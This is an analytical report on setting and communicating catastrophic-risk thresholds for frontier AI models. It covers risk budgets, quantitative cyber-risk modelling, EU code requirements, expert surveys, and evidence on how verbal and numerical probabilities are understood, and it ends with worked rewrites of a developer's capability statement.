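Suppose the developer releases three models in a year, each with safeguards and a 10% chance of having the capability. Each model alone uses half the budget. Whether the three together use 1.5 times the budget depends on what the developer is unsure about and how attackers behave.

The doubts about successive models are usually correlated, because the same team tests the models with the same tasks. If those tasks are a bad proxy for the capability in one model, they are probably a bad proxy in the next. Suppose each of three models has a 10% chance of having the capability. If the doubts are independent, the chance that at least one model has it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If the doubts are perfectly correlated, either all three models have it or none does, and the chance stays at 10%.

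Attackers may also need only one capable model. Somebody who has planned an attack with the first model doesn't become a second attacker when the next one comes out. On the other hand, a new model may be cheaper or have a gap in its safeguards that brings in people who couldn't use the old one. The total yearly risk, in units of 1 in 10,000, is then:

| | Attackers need only one capable model | Each capable model adds its own risk |
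|---|---|---|
| All three models share one doubt | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The doubts are independent | 1.4 | 1.5 |

So the three models could use anywhere from half to one and a half times the budget, even though the developer would state the same 10% for each.

The average in the right-hand column is the same in both rows, but the probability of the worst case differs. If the same doubt applies to all three models, there is a 10% chance that they all have the capability and that the true risk is fifteen times the budget. If the doubts are independent, that chance is only 0.1%. A regulator might accept a 0.1% chance of this outcome but not a 10% chance.

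A good experiment is more valuable when the same doubt applies to several models. If a laboratory trial shows that the proxy tasks were sound, the developer can lower its probability for all three models. If it shows that they were misleading, the developer has to raise all three probabilities, and may find that models it released months ago have put it over the budget. It can't then withdraw a model whose weights are public.

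The developer learns much less by waiting to see whether something goes wrong. Even if a model has the capability, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is 99.95%. By Bayes' rule, such a year lowers the 10% probability that the model has the capability by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so the developer shouldn't regain part of its risk budget on that basis.

### Several developers, one world

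A risk limit for each company doesn't limit the total risk to the public. If five developers each use half of a budget of 1 in 10,000, and their risks add up, the total is 2.5 in 10,000. In *Risk Tiers* (2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, Caputo, Campos and colleagues point out that discussions of risk management often focus on individual companies, while society accepts the risk from all of them together. They want companies to use more standardised methods so that governments can see how much risk each company adds.

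Measuring each contribution requires a baseline. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to count only the increase in risk that a model causes, since a developer isn't responsible for the cyberattacks that would have happened anyway. But it's unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' models. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and an attacker needs only one. Each company can truthfully report that withdrawing its own model would change almost nothing, so all five record a contribution of zero. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will.

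OpenAI's policy of sometimes lowering its requirements after a competitor's unsafe release has a similar weakness. Once the first dangerous model is out, every later company could claim that its own model doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

A government could avoid this by setting a limit on total risk and dividing it among developers and hazards. With five developers and three hazards, equal shares of a 1 in 10,000 limit would be 1 in 150,000 each. In the example, where a capable model with safeguards adds 5 in 10,000, a developer could release a model only if the probability that it had the capability was below 1.3%. Testing may not get the probability that low. In the earlier example of a model that might hide its ability, the probability could not fall below 2.4%, however many tests the model failed. The developer would have to improve its safeguards or get a larger share.

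Giving each hazard a separate share can also leave part of the risk budget unused. The US space industry used to have a limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast), but now has a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An operator whose rocket carries little toxic fuel can now accept more risk from debris, while the total stays about the same. An AI developer with strong safeguards against biological misuse could similarly use more of its risk budget on hacking, if the government thinks the harms are comparable.

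### When an extreme loss dominates

The budget in the example counts every event with at least 1,000 deaths equally. Suppose that a capable model would add a yearly chance of 5 in 10,000 of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and 1 in a million of an engineered pandemic that kills 100 million. The expected deaths per year are

attack: 5/10,000 × 1,000 = 0.5

pandemic: 1/1,000,000 × 100,000,000 = 100.

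The pandemic makes up 0.2% of the probability and 99.5% of the expected deaths. If the budget is stated in probability, the developer could ignore the pandemic and still report nearly the right use of the budget. If the government stated the budget in expected deaths, the result would depend almost entirely on the pandemic's probability of 1 in a million, which nobody can estimate well. Changing that estimate to 1 in 100,000 would raise the expected deaths tenfold, and no test could show that the change was wrong.

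Regulators who limit deaths in other industries commonly set several limits, with lower permitted probabilities for larger accidents. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to report the chance of at least 1,000 deaths separately from the chance of at least a million. A bad estimate of the most extreme case then can't distort the rest. Developers would still have to defend a number for that case, and a cautiously low capability threshold may be a more honest way to handle it.

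### From hacking scores to expected damage

In 2024 Koessler and colleagues described risk models for AI as underdeveloped. There are now some detailed ones for cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Murray and several of the others work at the non-profit SaferAI. Each model estimates yearly economic damage as

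number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, that becomes about $101 million, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.06. Modest increases in several factors can therefore matter more than a large increase in one. In the nine models, all four factors contributed to the increase, and no single factor was the main cause in all nine.

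Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success by splitting the attack into steps, such as getting into the network and moving through it. Experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one did. These probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent, whereas the product rule for safety cases requires independence.

The risk model represents AI ability using two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. Following the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could do every task up to a certain difficulty. A developer unsure of its AI model's ability can enter a probability for each level of difficulty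 instead of picking one. The estimate of damage then takes those probabilities into account, whereas a verdict would fix the ability at a single level.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts whom Murray and colleagues approached used a version of the Delphi method to estimate the effects for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other scenarios the researchers used five simulated experts based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. A computer then repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. The results formed a distribution of total damage.

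AI at the level of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimated risks were significantly higher in the study's other case, in which AI can do every task in both benchmarks. Models have improved since October 2025, so that case may now be the more relevant one.

The results are too uncertain to check against a tight budget. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates. In the earlier example, a factor of ten is the difference between using half the budget and using five times as much as it allows. In the human experts' distribution, at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes were also below the mean, because a minority of very bad ones pulled it up.

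Most of the disagreement was about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they do. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, while their quantities were up to 70% lower. This is some evidence that the chance of success is easier to agree on than the rest of the calculation, though not that the agreed estimates are correct. The evidence isn't strong because, as Murray and colleagues point out, a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no such limit.

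Some of the answers were odd. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online discussion of the method, a member of the team says that relying on two benchmarks is probably the method's main limitation, since some experts thought the task they were given had little to do with the step they had to estimate. The team is adding other evidence, including more realistic exercises on simulated networks.

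Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They argue that publishing the numbers is useful because critics can find the estimate they disagree with. A developer could already use such a model to see whether the number of attackers or the chance of success matters more, and direct its testing accordingly. To count the result against a risk budget, the developer would also have to estimate how much its safeguards reduce the damage, because the nine models assume that attackers have got around those safeguards.

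Few such models exist so far. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which models how AI could help attackers build programs that spread between computers and destroy data, notes that few published risk models explain how AI's cyber abilities might cause harm. The unreliability that led Koessler and colleagues to prefer capability thresholds remains, though it has become easier to measure since 2024.

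### The EU's rules on acceptable risk

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code from 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it promise to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each major risk. The estimates can be in words, such as "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", or in numbers, such as a percentage range with a range of damage in euros.

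The decision depends mainly on capability, much as Koessler and colleagues recommended. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and they may add risk estimates to the definition. They may proceed with a model only if they determine that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Each company chooses the level of risk it accepts, but it must set that level in advance and can't relax it just before a release, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

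A company that describes two of a model's risks as "moderate" will have trouble showing that the overall risk is acceptable, because the two labels can't be added. If it stated probabilities instead, it could at least add them to get an upper limit on the overall risk. Even then, the assessment covers one model at a time, so a company could comply at every release without ever working out the total risk from all its models.

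Signatories also have to leave a safety margin for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out what the model can do, and safeguards that attackers get around. The margin must also account for uncertainties such as the historical accuracy of similar assessments. To measure that accuracy, a company needs a record of its past verdicts and what turned out to be true. If three of its last ten "not reached" verdicts had proved wrong, it would need a much wider margin than a company with none wrong in ten.

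The Commission asks for something closer to a stated probability for future models. Signatories have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and they may give the estimate as a probability distribution. A company could therefore tell the EU's AI Office that it has a 30% chance of reaching the next tier by June, then report in June only that the new model is below that tier.

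### What experts want from risk thresholds

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The experts wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions about releasing a model (an average of 1.22), but agreed that the lack of reliable estimates makes such thresholds hard to set and apply (1.23). They were more worried that companies would downplay risks to stay below the thresholds (1.44).

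The experts strongly supported further scrutiny before release when a model exceeds a risk threshold (1.49). Their average response was 0.00 on whether exceeding the threshold should automatically block release, which could mean that most had no opinion or that support and opposition balanced out. Either way, the survey gives little support for a budget that a developer may never exceed. The survey also recorded opinion before the cyber models and the EU code existed, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have suggested that thresholds are desirable.

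Koessler and colleagues' main recommendation is that companies base capability thresholds on risk thresholds. Asked whether companies should do this, people from the private sector averaged −0.08, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. Companies may know better than others how weak the risk estimates are, or they may prefer to set thresholds without having to justify them by a level of risk.

The memo by Caputo and colleagues from the 2025 Oxford meeting favours numbers more strongly. They recommend quantitative tiers wherever the risk can be modelled, and think cybersecurity is a good place to start because smaller attacks will provide data before larger ones happen. If a risk can't be quantified, they would define tiers by harmful scenarios, and use capability alone only if that fails too. They also recommend a safety buffer that grows with the possible measurement error and the severity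 of the risk. Schuett worked on this memo, the survey and the 2024 paper, and several SaferAI researchers worked on the memo, so the overlap in their recommendations is weaker support than agreement among separate groups would be.

Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to connect the tiers to safeguards. Under a risk budget, a company estimates how much each safeguard reduces the risk and can choose the cheapest combination that brings a model below the limit. Under the second approach, a regulator requires particular safeguards for every model in a tier, whatever they cost. Caputo and colleagues think the second may be better while the science is immature, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk. Their example of a safeguard that may be worth requiring regardless of cost is protecting model weights from theft. A regulator that requires this for every model above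 a certain level needs to know only whether a model is above that level, so a yes/no verdict is enough.

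## Words, single numbers, ranges and the charge of false precision

A regulator that only needs to know whether a model is above a certain level can use a yes/no verdict. Anyone who wants the probability has to rely on the developer's wording, and many professional risk assessors prefer not to give a number because they think it would be falsely precise. This objection combines several complaints: no data support the number, it looks more certain than it is, readers will drop the caveats, and a single figure hides disagreement among the assessors.

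Both words and numbers have misled decision-makers before famous disasters. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, in which US-backed exiles tried to overthrow Cuba's government, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean good odds. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) compares this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had serious worries about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that left out much of the uncertainty.

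### A number with no data behind it

John Stuart Mill thought probability estimates were worthless unless they came from large amounts of reliable data, and Keynes wrote of some future events that "we simply do not know". Like those events, a new AI model is unique. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) give the usual reply that every event is unique in some respects, and that how unique it is depends on which other events it is grouped with. For example, a developer testing a new model may already have tested ten others that got similar scores.

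The complaint can be tested, because if people's estimates for one-off events contain no information beyond "likely" or "unlikely", rounding them to a few categories shouldn't make them less accurate. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers had made between 2011 and 2015. The volunteers answered 380 yes/no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

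The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event occurs and 0.36 if it doesn't. They then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category and recalculated the scores. The table gives the average increase in error.

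| Forecasters | Seven official intelligence terms | Three equal categories | Two equal categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Everyone | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Trained groups | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. For the median question, rounding their forecasts to three categories raised their error by 55%. Their percentage increases are so large partly because their original errors were tiny.

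So coarse categories lost some of the information in the estimates, but for most forecasters, seven well-chosen categories kept nearly all of it. On a typical question, rounding did no measurable harm once there were about six categories, although 42% of questions needed more than seven. If a developer's assessors are about as good as the untrained volunteers, "23%" is hardly better than a defined word like "unlikely". Both are better than a choice between "reached", "not reached" and "cannot rule out". A reader who takes "cannot rule out" to mean 50%, when well-calibrated assessors think 10%, has an expected Brier score of 0.25 instead of 0.09.

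The evidence that precision helps is weakest for small probabilities, which matter most here. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts below 14% to a single value, the average error across all forecasters rose by 3.4%, but the error on the median question fell slightly. Under a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding these forecasts reduced even the average error. Many people who said 1% or 2% were apparently too confident, but superforecasters lost a lot of accuracy when their forecasts in this range were rounded. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, which fits the superforecasters' results better than everyone else's.

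A developer whose action threshold is 6.25% would add the safeguard at 10% but not at 2%. Rounding to seven equal categories turns both estimates into 7%. Assessors therefore have to distinguish between such probabilities, which ordinary forecasters did badly, and rounding the answer doesn't solve the problem.

How far these results apply to AI is debatable. The forecasts looked an average of 76 days ahead, and every question had a definite answer that the forecasters eventually learned, whereas assessors of dangerous capabilities seldom find out whether they were right. The study also had no group that wrote its forecasts in words, since the researchers rounded numbers afterwards. On the other hand, a capability determination is about what a model can do now, and Friedman and colleagues expect judgements about the present to be easier than forecasts, though they had no data to check this.

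Encouragingly, they found that education, numeracy and thinking style did little to predict whose estimates lost accuracy when rounded. Working in a team helped, as did an hour of training in probability. People who answered more questions also lost more accuracy from rounding, perhaps because they had more practice or just because small losses are easier to detect in a larger sample. A developer could provide the training and teamwork straight away, but it has few determinations to practise on.

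### Looking firmer than it is

In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council said it avoided exact figures because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". Assessors can partly address this worry by rounding sensibly. A developer whose spreadsheet gives 11.3% can write "about 10%". Three-quarters of the forecasts in the political study were multiples of five percentage points, although the forecasters could have used any whole number.

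Rounding a probability doesn't fully solve the problem of false precision, because readers may trust even a round number too much. Weather research provides some evidence on how people use stated uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) had participants use forecasts of the overnight low temperature to decide whether to salt roads. Participants made better decisions when the forecast included its uncertainty, and forecast errors had less effect.

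The advantage for decisions is easy to explain, since a road manager who hears only "a low of 34°F" can't tell whether freezing is likely enough to make salting worth its cost. The advantage for trust is less obvious. LeClerc and Joslyn (2011), in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, suggested that a forecast might seem more correct if it gives a range that includes the actual weather. For example, a low of 31°F would make a forecast of 34°F look wrong but would fall within a forecast of 30°F to 38°F.

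More trust in forecasts is an improvement only if the forecasts are accurate. In the road-salting experiment, participants trusted forecasts with small errors more than forecasts with large ones, so their trust responded to quality. People who read a developer's probabilities can't correct their trust this way, because they won't quickly find out whether the model had the capability. The experiment is good evidence that non-experts can use a probability to make a decision, but much weaker evidence about whether they would notice a bad one.

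### Readers who drop the caveats

Readers who ignore qualifications may also ignore the definitions behind words, so this complaint applies to verdicts too. Budescu and two colleagues tested whether readers ignore definitions, using the probability words of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which publishes a table defining them. "Very likely" means above 90%, for example, and "very unlikely" means below 10%.

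In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009), 223 volunteers from a university community read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the intended probability and the lowest and highest values they thought it could have. One group saw only the sentences. Another also saw a table defining the probability words and could reopen it at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each probability word.

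| Phrase (official meaning) | Reader's whole range fits, no table | Reader's whole range fits, with table | Range entirely outside, no table | Range entirely outside, with table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (above 90%) | 3% | 6% | 32% | 27% |
| Likely (above 66%) | 8% | 16% | 19% | 13% |
| Unlikely (below 33%) | 9% | 24% | 19% | 16% |
| Very unlikely (below 10%) | 5% | 8% | 51% | 52% |

Requiring a reader's whole range to fit within the official one is a strict test, and most readers who failed it gave ranges that overlapped with the official one. But their best estimates also tended to fall outside the official range, always towards the middle of the scale. About half of the readers thought "very unlikely" couldn't mean anything below 10%, even though they could see the definition with one click. Anthropic has called it "very unlikely" that its models have one kind of hidden misalignment,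 and readers may take that to mean a much higher probability than the company intends.

The phrase "cannot rule out" may be even worse, because it contains two negatives and has no official definition for readers to look up. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the same data in *Never Say “Not”* and found that negative wording made people's judgements of probability worse. The table shows a similar pattern, as more readers were entirely wrong about "very unlikely" than about "very likely". However, the IPCC sentences didn't include "cannot rule out".

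Printing the numeric range next to a probability word conveys its meaning better than putting the range in a separate table. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises an experiment with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. The researchers randomly assigned people to see either the words, with the table available, or the words with the range in the same sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". With the range in the sentence, people's estimates were closer to the official meanings, they distinguished the phrases better, and speakers of different languages agreed more.

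Another improvement is to define the words the way people already use them. Budescu reports that about 40% of estimates from British and Australian readers fell within ranges based on everyday usage in a US sample, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own ranges. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that scales built this way were also better understood than the official scales used by US and British intelligence. Most of the British and Australian estimates still fell outside the intended range, so a developer shouldn't rely on the words alone.

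Of this research, the reading experiments probably apply best to AI. They test whether readers understand what the writer meant, which doesn't depend on how rare the event is or whether anyone ever learns the answer. The main doubt is about the audience, since a safety official may read a system card more carefully than a volunteer paid $10, although Kennedy also had good reason to read his report carefully.

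### Disagreement behind one figure

In the earlier example, five experts gave probabilities of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 60%, with a mean of 22%. The mean would be the same if all five had said 22%, so a reader who saw only the mean would miss that one expert may know something alarming. This is a valid complaint about single numbers and a reason to publish the individual estimates. A yes/no verdict would hide more, since four of the five experts gave 20% or less and the group might well report "not reached".

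US intelligence agencies published a disagreement alongside a joint conclusion in their 2017 report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin had aimed to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had only "moderate confidence". Friedman and colleagues point out that such phrases blur the difference between how likely a claim is and how good the evidence for judging it is. If the agencies had also given percentages, readers could have told whether the NSA thought the claim less likely or just had weaker evidence for it.

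### The objection from safety engineering

The most damaging criticism of numerical confidence comes from two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016). In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, they examined twelve methods for calculating how confident to be in a safety argument. They reproduced each method's published example where they could, then changed it slightly to see whether the result still made sense. For nine of the twelve, they found a variation that gave an implausible answer. Two of the other three had no example they could reproduce.

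In one case, a system had 21 hazards and good evidence that each was under control. The method gave a score of 0.80 to the claim that the system was safe. Graydon and Holloway then changed the evidence on one hazard so that it strongly suggested the hazard was *not* under control. The score fell only to 0.77, because the good evidence on the other hazards outweighed the bad. Next they relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anybody knew about it, and the score dropped to 0.08.

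Another method calculates confidence that a system is safe partly from confidence that engineers have found all its hazards. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence in the list of hazards from 99.9% to 0.1%, the calculated confidence in safety fell from 90% to 86%. Someone with almost no confidence in the list should not be 86% sure that the system is safe.

Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that the methods work, and found almost none. For one method, 31 master's students had assessed sample arguments, but the researchers had used the same data to set up and test the method. For another, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed in a survey that it would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway conclude that there is "no plausible justification" for relying on any of these methods to decide whether to put a critical system into service. They add that a number of unknown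 quality may be riskier than a description of unknown quality, because readers are more likely to trust the number.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these failures. They calculate a probability only after the argument has passed a logical check, in which every claim must be judged true. In the case of the 21 hazards, assessors couldn't honestly accept the claim that the failing hazard is under control, so they would stop before calculating anything. For the incomplete list, the method multiplies confidence in the list by confidence in the rest of the argument. If these are 85% and 90%, the result is 76.5%, and it approaches zero as confidence in the list does.

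The answer to the first example depends on a yes/no check, so it supports using numbers alongside verdicts more than replacing verdicts with numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby have also stopped recommending their older product and sum-of-doubts rules for general use, because these give very low confidence in the main conclusion of any large argument and take little account of how its parts fit together. Under those rules, Barrett and colleagues needed 99.3% confidence in each of seven components to reach 95% overall, so the difficulty they found may be partly due to the rules.

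A method can avoid known absurdities and still be inaccurate. Graydon and Holloway suggest more direct tests. A method should give similar results when different people apply it to the same argument, and when it is applied to different reasonable arguments about the same system. Across many systems, those given higher confidence should have fewer accidents. An AI developer could run the first two tests now by giving the same evidence to two separate teams. Comparing confidence with accidents would require a long record, which nobody has for AI.

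This criticism applies to confidence calculated from the parts of an argument. It doesn't directly apply to a probability that experts estimate as a whole or that assessors get by updating on a trial's results, though those numbers need checking too. Graydon and Holloway also complain that few of the methods include guidance on using the result. A reader who sees "80% confidence" can't tell whether that is enough. A developer can avoid this problem by publishing its action threshold with the probability.

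### When a very small number is worse

The charge of false precision is strongest for tiny risks, as a formula in Bloomfield and Rushby's report helps to show. If P is the probability that a safety argument is correct, the overall risk is

P × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk if it isn't).

Suppose a developer argues that its model adds a yearly catastrophe risk of 1 in 10 million. It is 95% confident in the argument, and the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if the argument were wrong (all figures invented). The overall risk is

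0.95 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.05 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1/200,000.

This is about fifty times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. If the developer states a risk like 1 in 10 million, it would have to be about 99.9% sure of its argument just to keep the overall risk within twice that figure.

A 20% probability that a model has a dangerous capability is much less sensitive to flaws in the reasoning behind it. If there is a 5% chance that the reasoning is worthless, and the assessors would otherwise say 50%, the corrected figure is 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 50% = 21.5%. This is another reason to publish a probability for the capability even if the developer won't publish one for a catastrophe.

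### What "5% to 30%" can mean

Giving a range seems an obvious way to avoid false precision, but the same range can mean very different things:

- The most optimistic assessor says 5% and the most pessimistic says 30%.
- The probability is 5% if testers drew out nearly everything the model can do, and 30% if they missed a lot.
- Novices who use the model succeed between 5% and 30% of the time. This is a range for a success rate and doesn't say how likely the model is to have crossed a threshold.
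- The developer has chosen a word, such as "unlikely", that it defines as 5% to 30%.
- The assessors think the evidence supports no single probability, only these limits.

Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that the likelihood words in the IPCC's established scale have neither of the two standard statistical interpretations, because the panel calculates some of them with Bayesian methods and others with methods that don't assign probabilities to hypotheses. A developer that combines trials, expert surveys and simulations could easily mix meanings in the same way, so it should state which method produced each range.

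The last item on the list is an imprecise probability, which betting can illustrate. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the model has crossed the threshold. An assessor with an ordinary probability of 20% would buy the ticket below 20p and sell it above 20p. An assessor with an imprecise probability of 5% to 30% would buy below 5p and sell above 30p, but wouldn't trade in between.

Another way is to split the assessor's opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which must add up to 1. Several of the methods that Graydon and Holloway reviewed do this. A range of 5% to 30% corresponds to a belief of 0.05, a disbelief of 0.70 and an uncertainty of 0.25. The upper limit is the belief plus the uncertainty, because all the uncertainty might be resolved in favour of the claim. Splitting the opinion this way can distinguish between two assessors who would both say "50%" if they had to pick a number.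 One has run many tests and found the evidence evenly balanced (0.5, 0.5, 0), while the other has no evidence (0, 0, 1).

Friedman and colleagues defend single numbers against the charge of false precision. They argue that if the probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 5% and 30%, the assessor can simply say 17.5%. They are right for a single decision, because expected loss rises linearly with the probability, so only the average matters. An assessor who uses an imprecise probability would answer that nothing justifies treating every value in the range as equally likely. Even if 17.5% is good enough for today's decision, the range can help the developer decide whether to run another test.

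### Acting on a range

A range can lie on both sides of an action threshold. In the earlier example with four measures, full safeguards are better than close monitoring above 9%, and a range of 5% to 30% includes that point. The expected costs are:

| Measure | At 5% | At 17.5% | At 30% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary release | 50 | 175 | 300 | 190 |
| Close monitoring | 40 | 127.5 | 215 | 105 |
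| Full safeguards | 60 | 85 | 110 | 20 |
| Delay | 200 | 200 | 200 | 160 |

The developer could compare the measures at the midpoint of the range or, more cautiously, at the worst probability in it. It could also minimise regret, which is how much more a measure costs than the best alternative would have. Full safeguards are the best choice under all three rules. Adding them unnecessarily costs at most 20, while leaving them off could cost 105 or more, so the developer doesn't need to settle where in the range the probability lies.

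The rules lead to different choices when the range is 3% to 12%. At the midpoint, monitoring costs 57.5 and full safeguards cost 65, so monitoring is better. Monitoring's largest regret is also smaller, at 15 compared with 30. But at 12%, full safeguards cost 74 and monitoring costs 89, so full safeguards are better under the cautious rule. The developer should choose its rule in advance, as it should the method for averaging experts' estimates.

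Even a rough range is useful to a cautious developer. With no estimate, the developer in this example would have to delay every model under Wald's minimax rule, however harmless it seemed. With a range of 5% to 30%, the developer can apply the same worst-case reasoning and release the model with safeguards, because the assessors have ruled out probabilities above 30%.

### Ranges so wide that they say nothing

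A developer that reports "2% to 90%" is saying little more than "cannot rule out." Almost any outcome is compatible with that range, so the developer can hardly be proved wrong. If wide ranges had no drawbacks for developers, a cautious communications department would always use them. Developers also have other incentives to shade their numbers.

Even a wide range has visible limits. A government with a threshold of 1% can act on "2% to 90%", because the whole range is above it, but can't be sure that "cannot rule out" means more than 1%. Readers can also see that the range gives little information and ask why, while "cannot rule out" sounds much the same whether the developer knows a lot or nothing.

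A better remedy is to require a best estimate within the range. The developer could write "between 2% and 90%, with a best estimate of 30%". Other people can use the 30% in their own calculations and score it later. Readers can still see from the width of the range that the estimate may change a lot, but the developer can't use the range to avoid giving one.

### One sentence rewritten three ways

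On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that preliminary test results for GPT-6 Astra were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". The versions below rewrite this statement for the cybersecurity threshold. Their probabilities and details about tests and assessors are invented and are not evidence of what OpenAI believed. Each version also defines "many", which OpenAI's framework does not.

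With words and a defined range:

> As of 7 August 2026, we think it is about as likely as not (35% to 65%) that Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. We take "many" hardened systems to mean at least ten.

With a single number and reasons:

> As of 7 August 2026, we put the probability that Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity at 45%. We take "many" hardened systems to mean at least ten. Astra completed most of our hardest exercises without help, which few models below the threshold could do. We did not go higher because some of the flaws in those exercises may have been in its training data.

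With a range and what would move it:

> As of 7 August 2026, our median estimate of the probability that Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity is 45%, and our eight assessors' estimates range from 25% to 70%. We take "many" hardened systems to mean at least ten. The lower estimates come from assessors who think our exercises are much easier than real attacks. By 28 August, outside experts will have tested Astra on a hardened browser. We expect to raise our estimate to about 85% if Astra breaks out without human help, and to lower it to about 20% if Astra fails.

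A government that would act at 10% can act on any of the three, but not confidently on OpenAI's original sentence, which might have meant 5%. A government that would act only above 40% can decide from the single number, 45%, but not from the defined words, which cover 35% to 65%. The reasons also give critics something specific to dispute. For example, a security expert who knows that the flaws were too recent to be in the training data could tell OpenAI that 45% is too low.

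Only the last version helps a reader decide whether to wait for more evidence. It also lets readers check whether the numbers are consistent. Before the browser test, the two possible later estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average to the present one. If q is the chance that Astra breaks out, then

0.85q + 0.20(1 − q) = 0.45,

so q is about 38%. If the developer told a reporter that it fully expected Astra to break out, a reader could point out that its estimate should already be close to 85%.

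The browser test in this version is modelled on one that OpenAI later reported, so its inclusion doesn't show foresight. But a developer usually knows which tests it has scheduled, and could say what it expects to conclude from each result.

The longest version is also the easiest to misquote. A headline might turn it into "up to 70% chance that AI can hack anything", or drop the range. The IPCC experiments suggest that readers won't look for definitions elsewhere, so the opening clause should make sense by itself. In the last version, that clause contains the date, the claim and the median, so someone who copies nothing else still has a usable estimate.

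## Whether a probability can bind a developer as a yes/no trigger does

A yes/no verdict can oblige a developer to act if the developer has promised in advance to act on it, whereas a well-worded probability shows what the developer believes without obliging it to do anything. This is probably the best argument for keeping verdicts, because it holds even if they are no more accurate or informative than probabilities.

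### Promises that don't need an agreed probability

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) makes a detailed case for such commitments. Its author, Holden Karnofsky, helped develop the idea in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy. His main example is a model whose advice could give a novice a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer promises that determined users will reliably fail to get this advice, and that terrorists will be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights. Until it can keep both promises, the developer doesn't release or even store such a model.

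People who disagree about the risk can all support a promise to strengthen safeguards if a model has the dangerous capability. Those who expect the capability next year think the promise will soon bring stronger safeguards, while those who think the capability will never appear expect to pay for little more than testing. If they had to agree on a probability first, they might never get to discussing safeguards.

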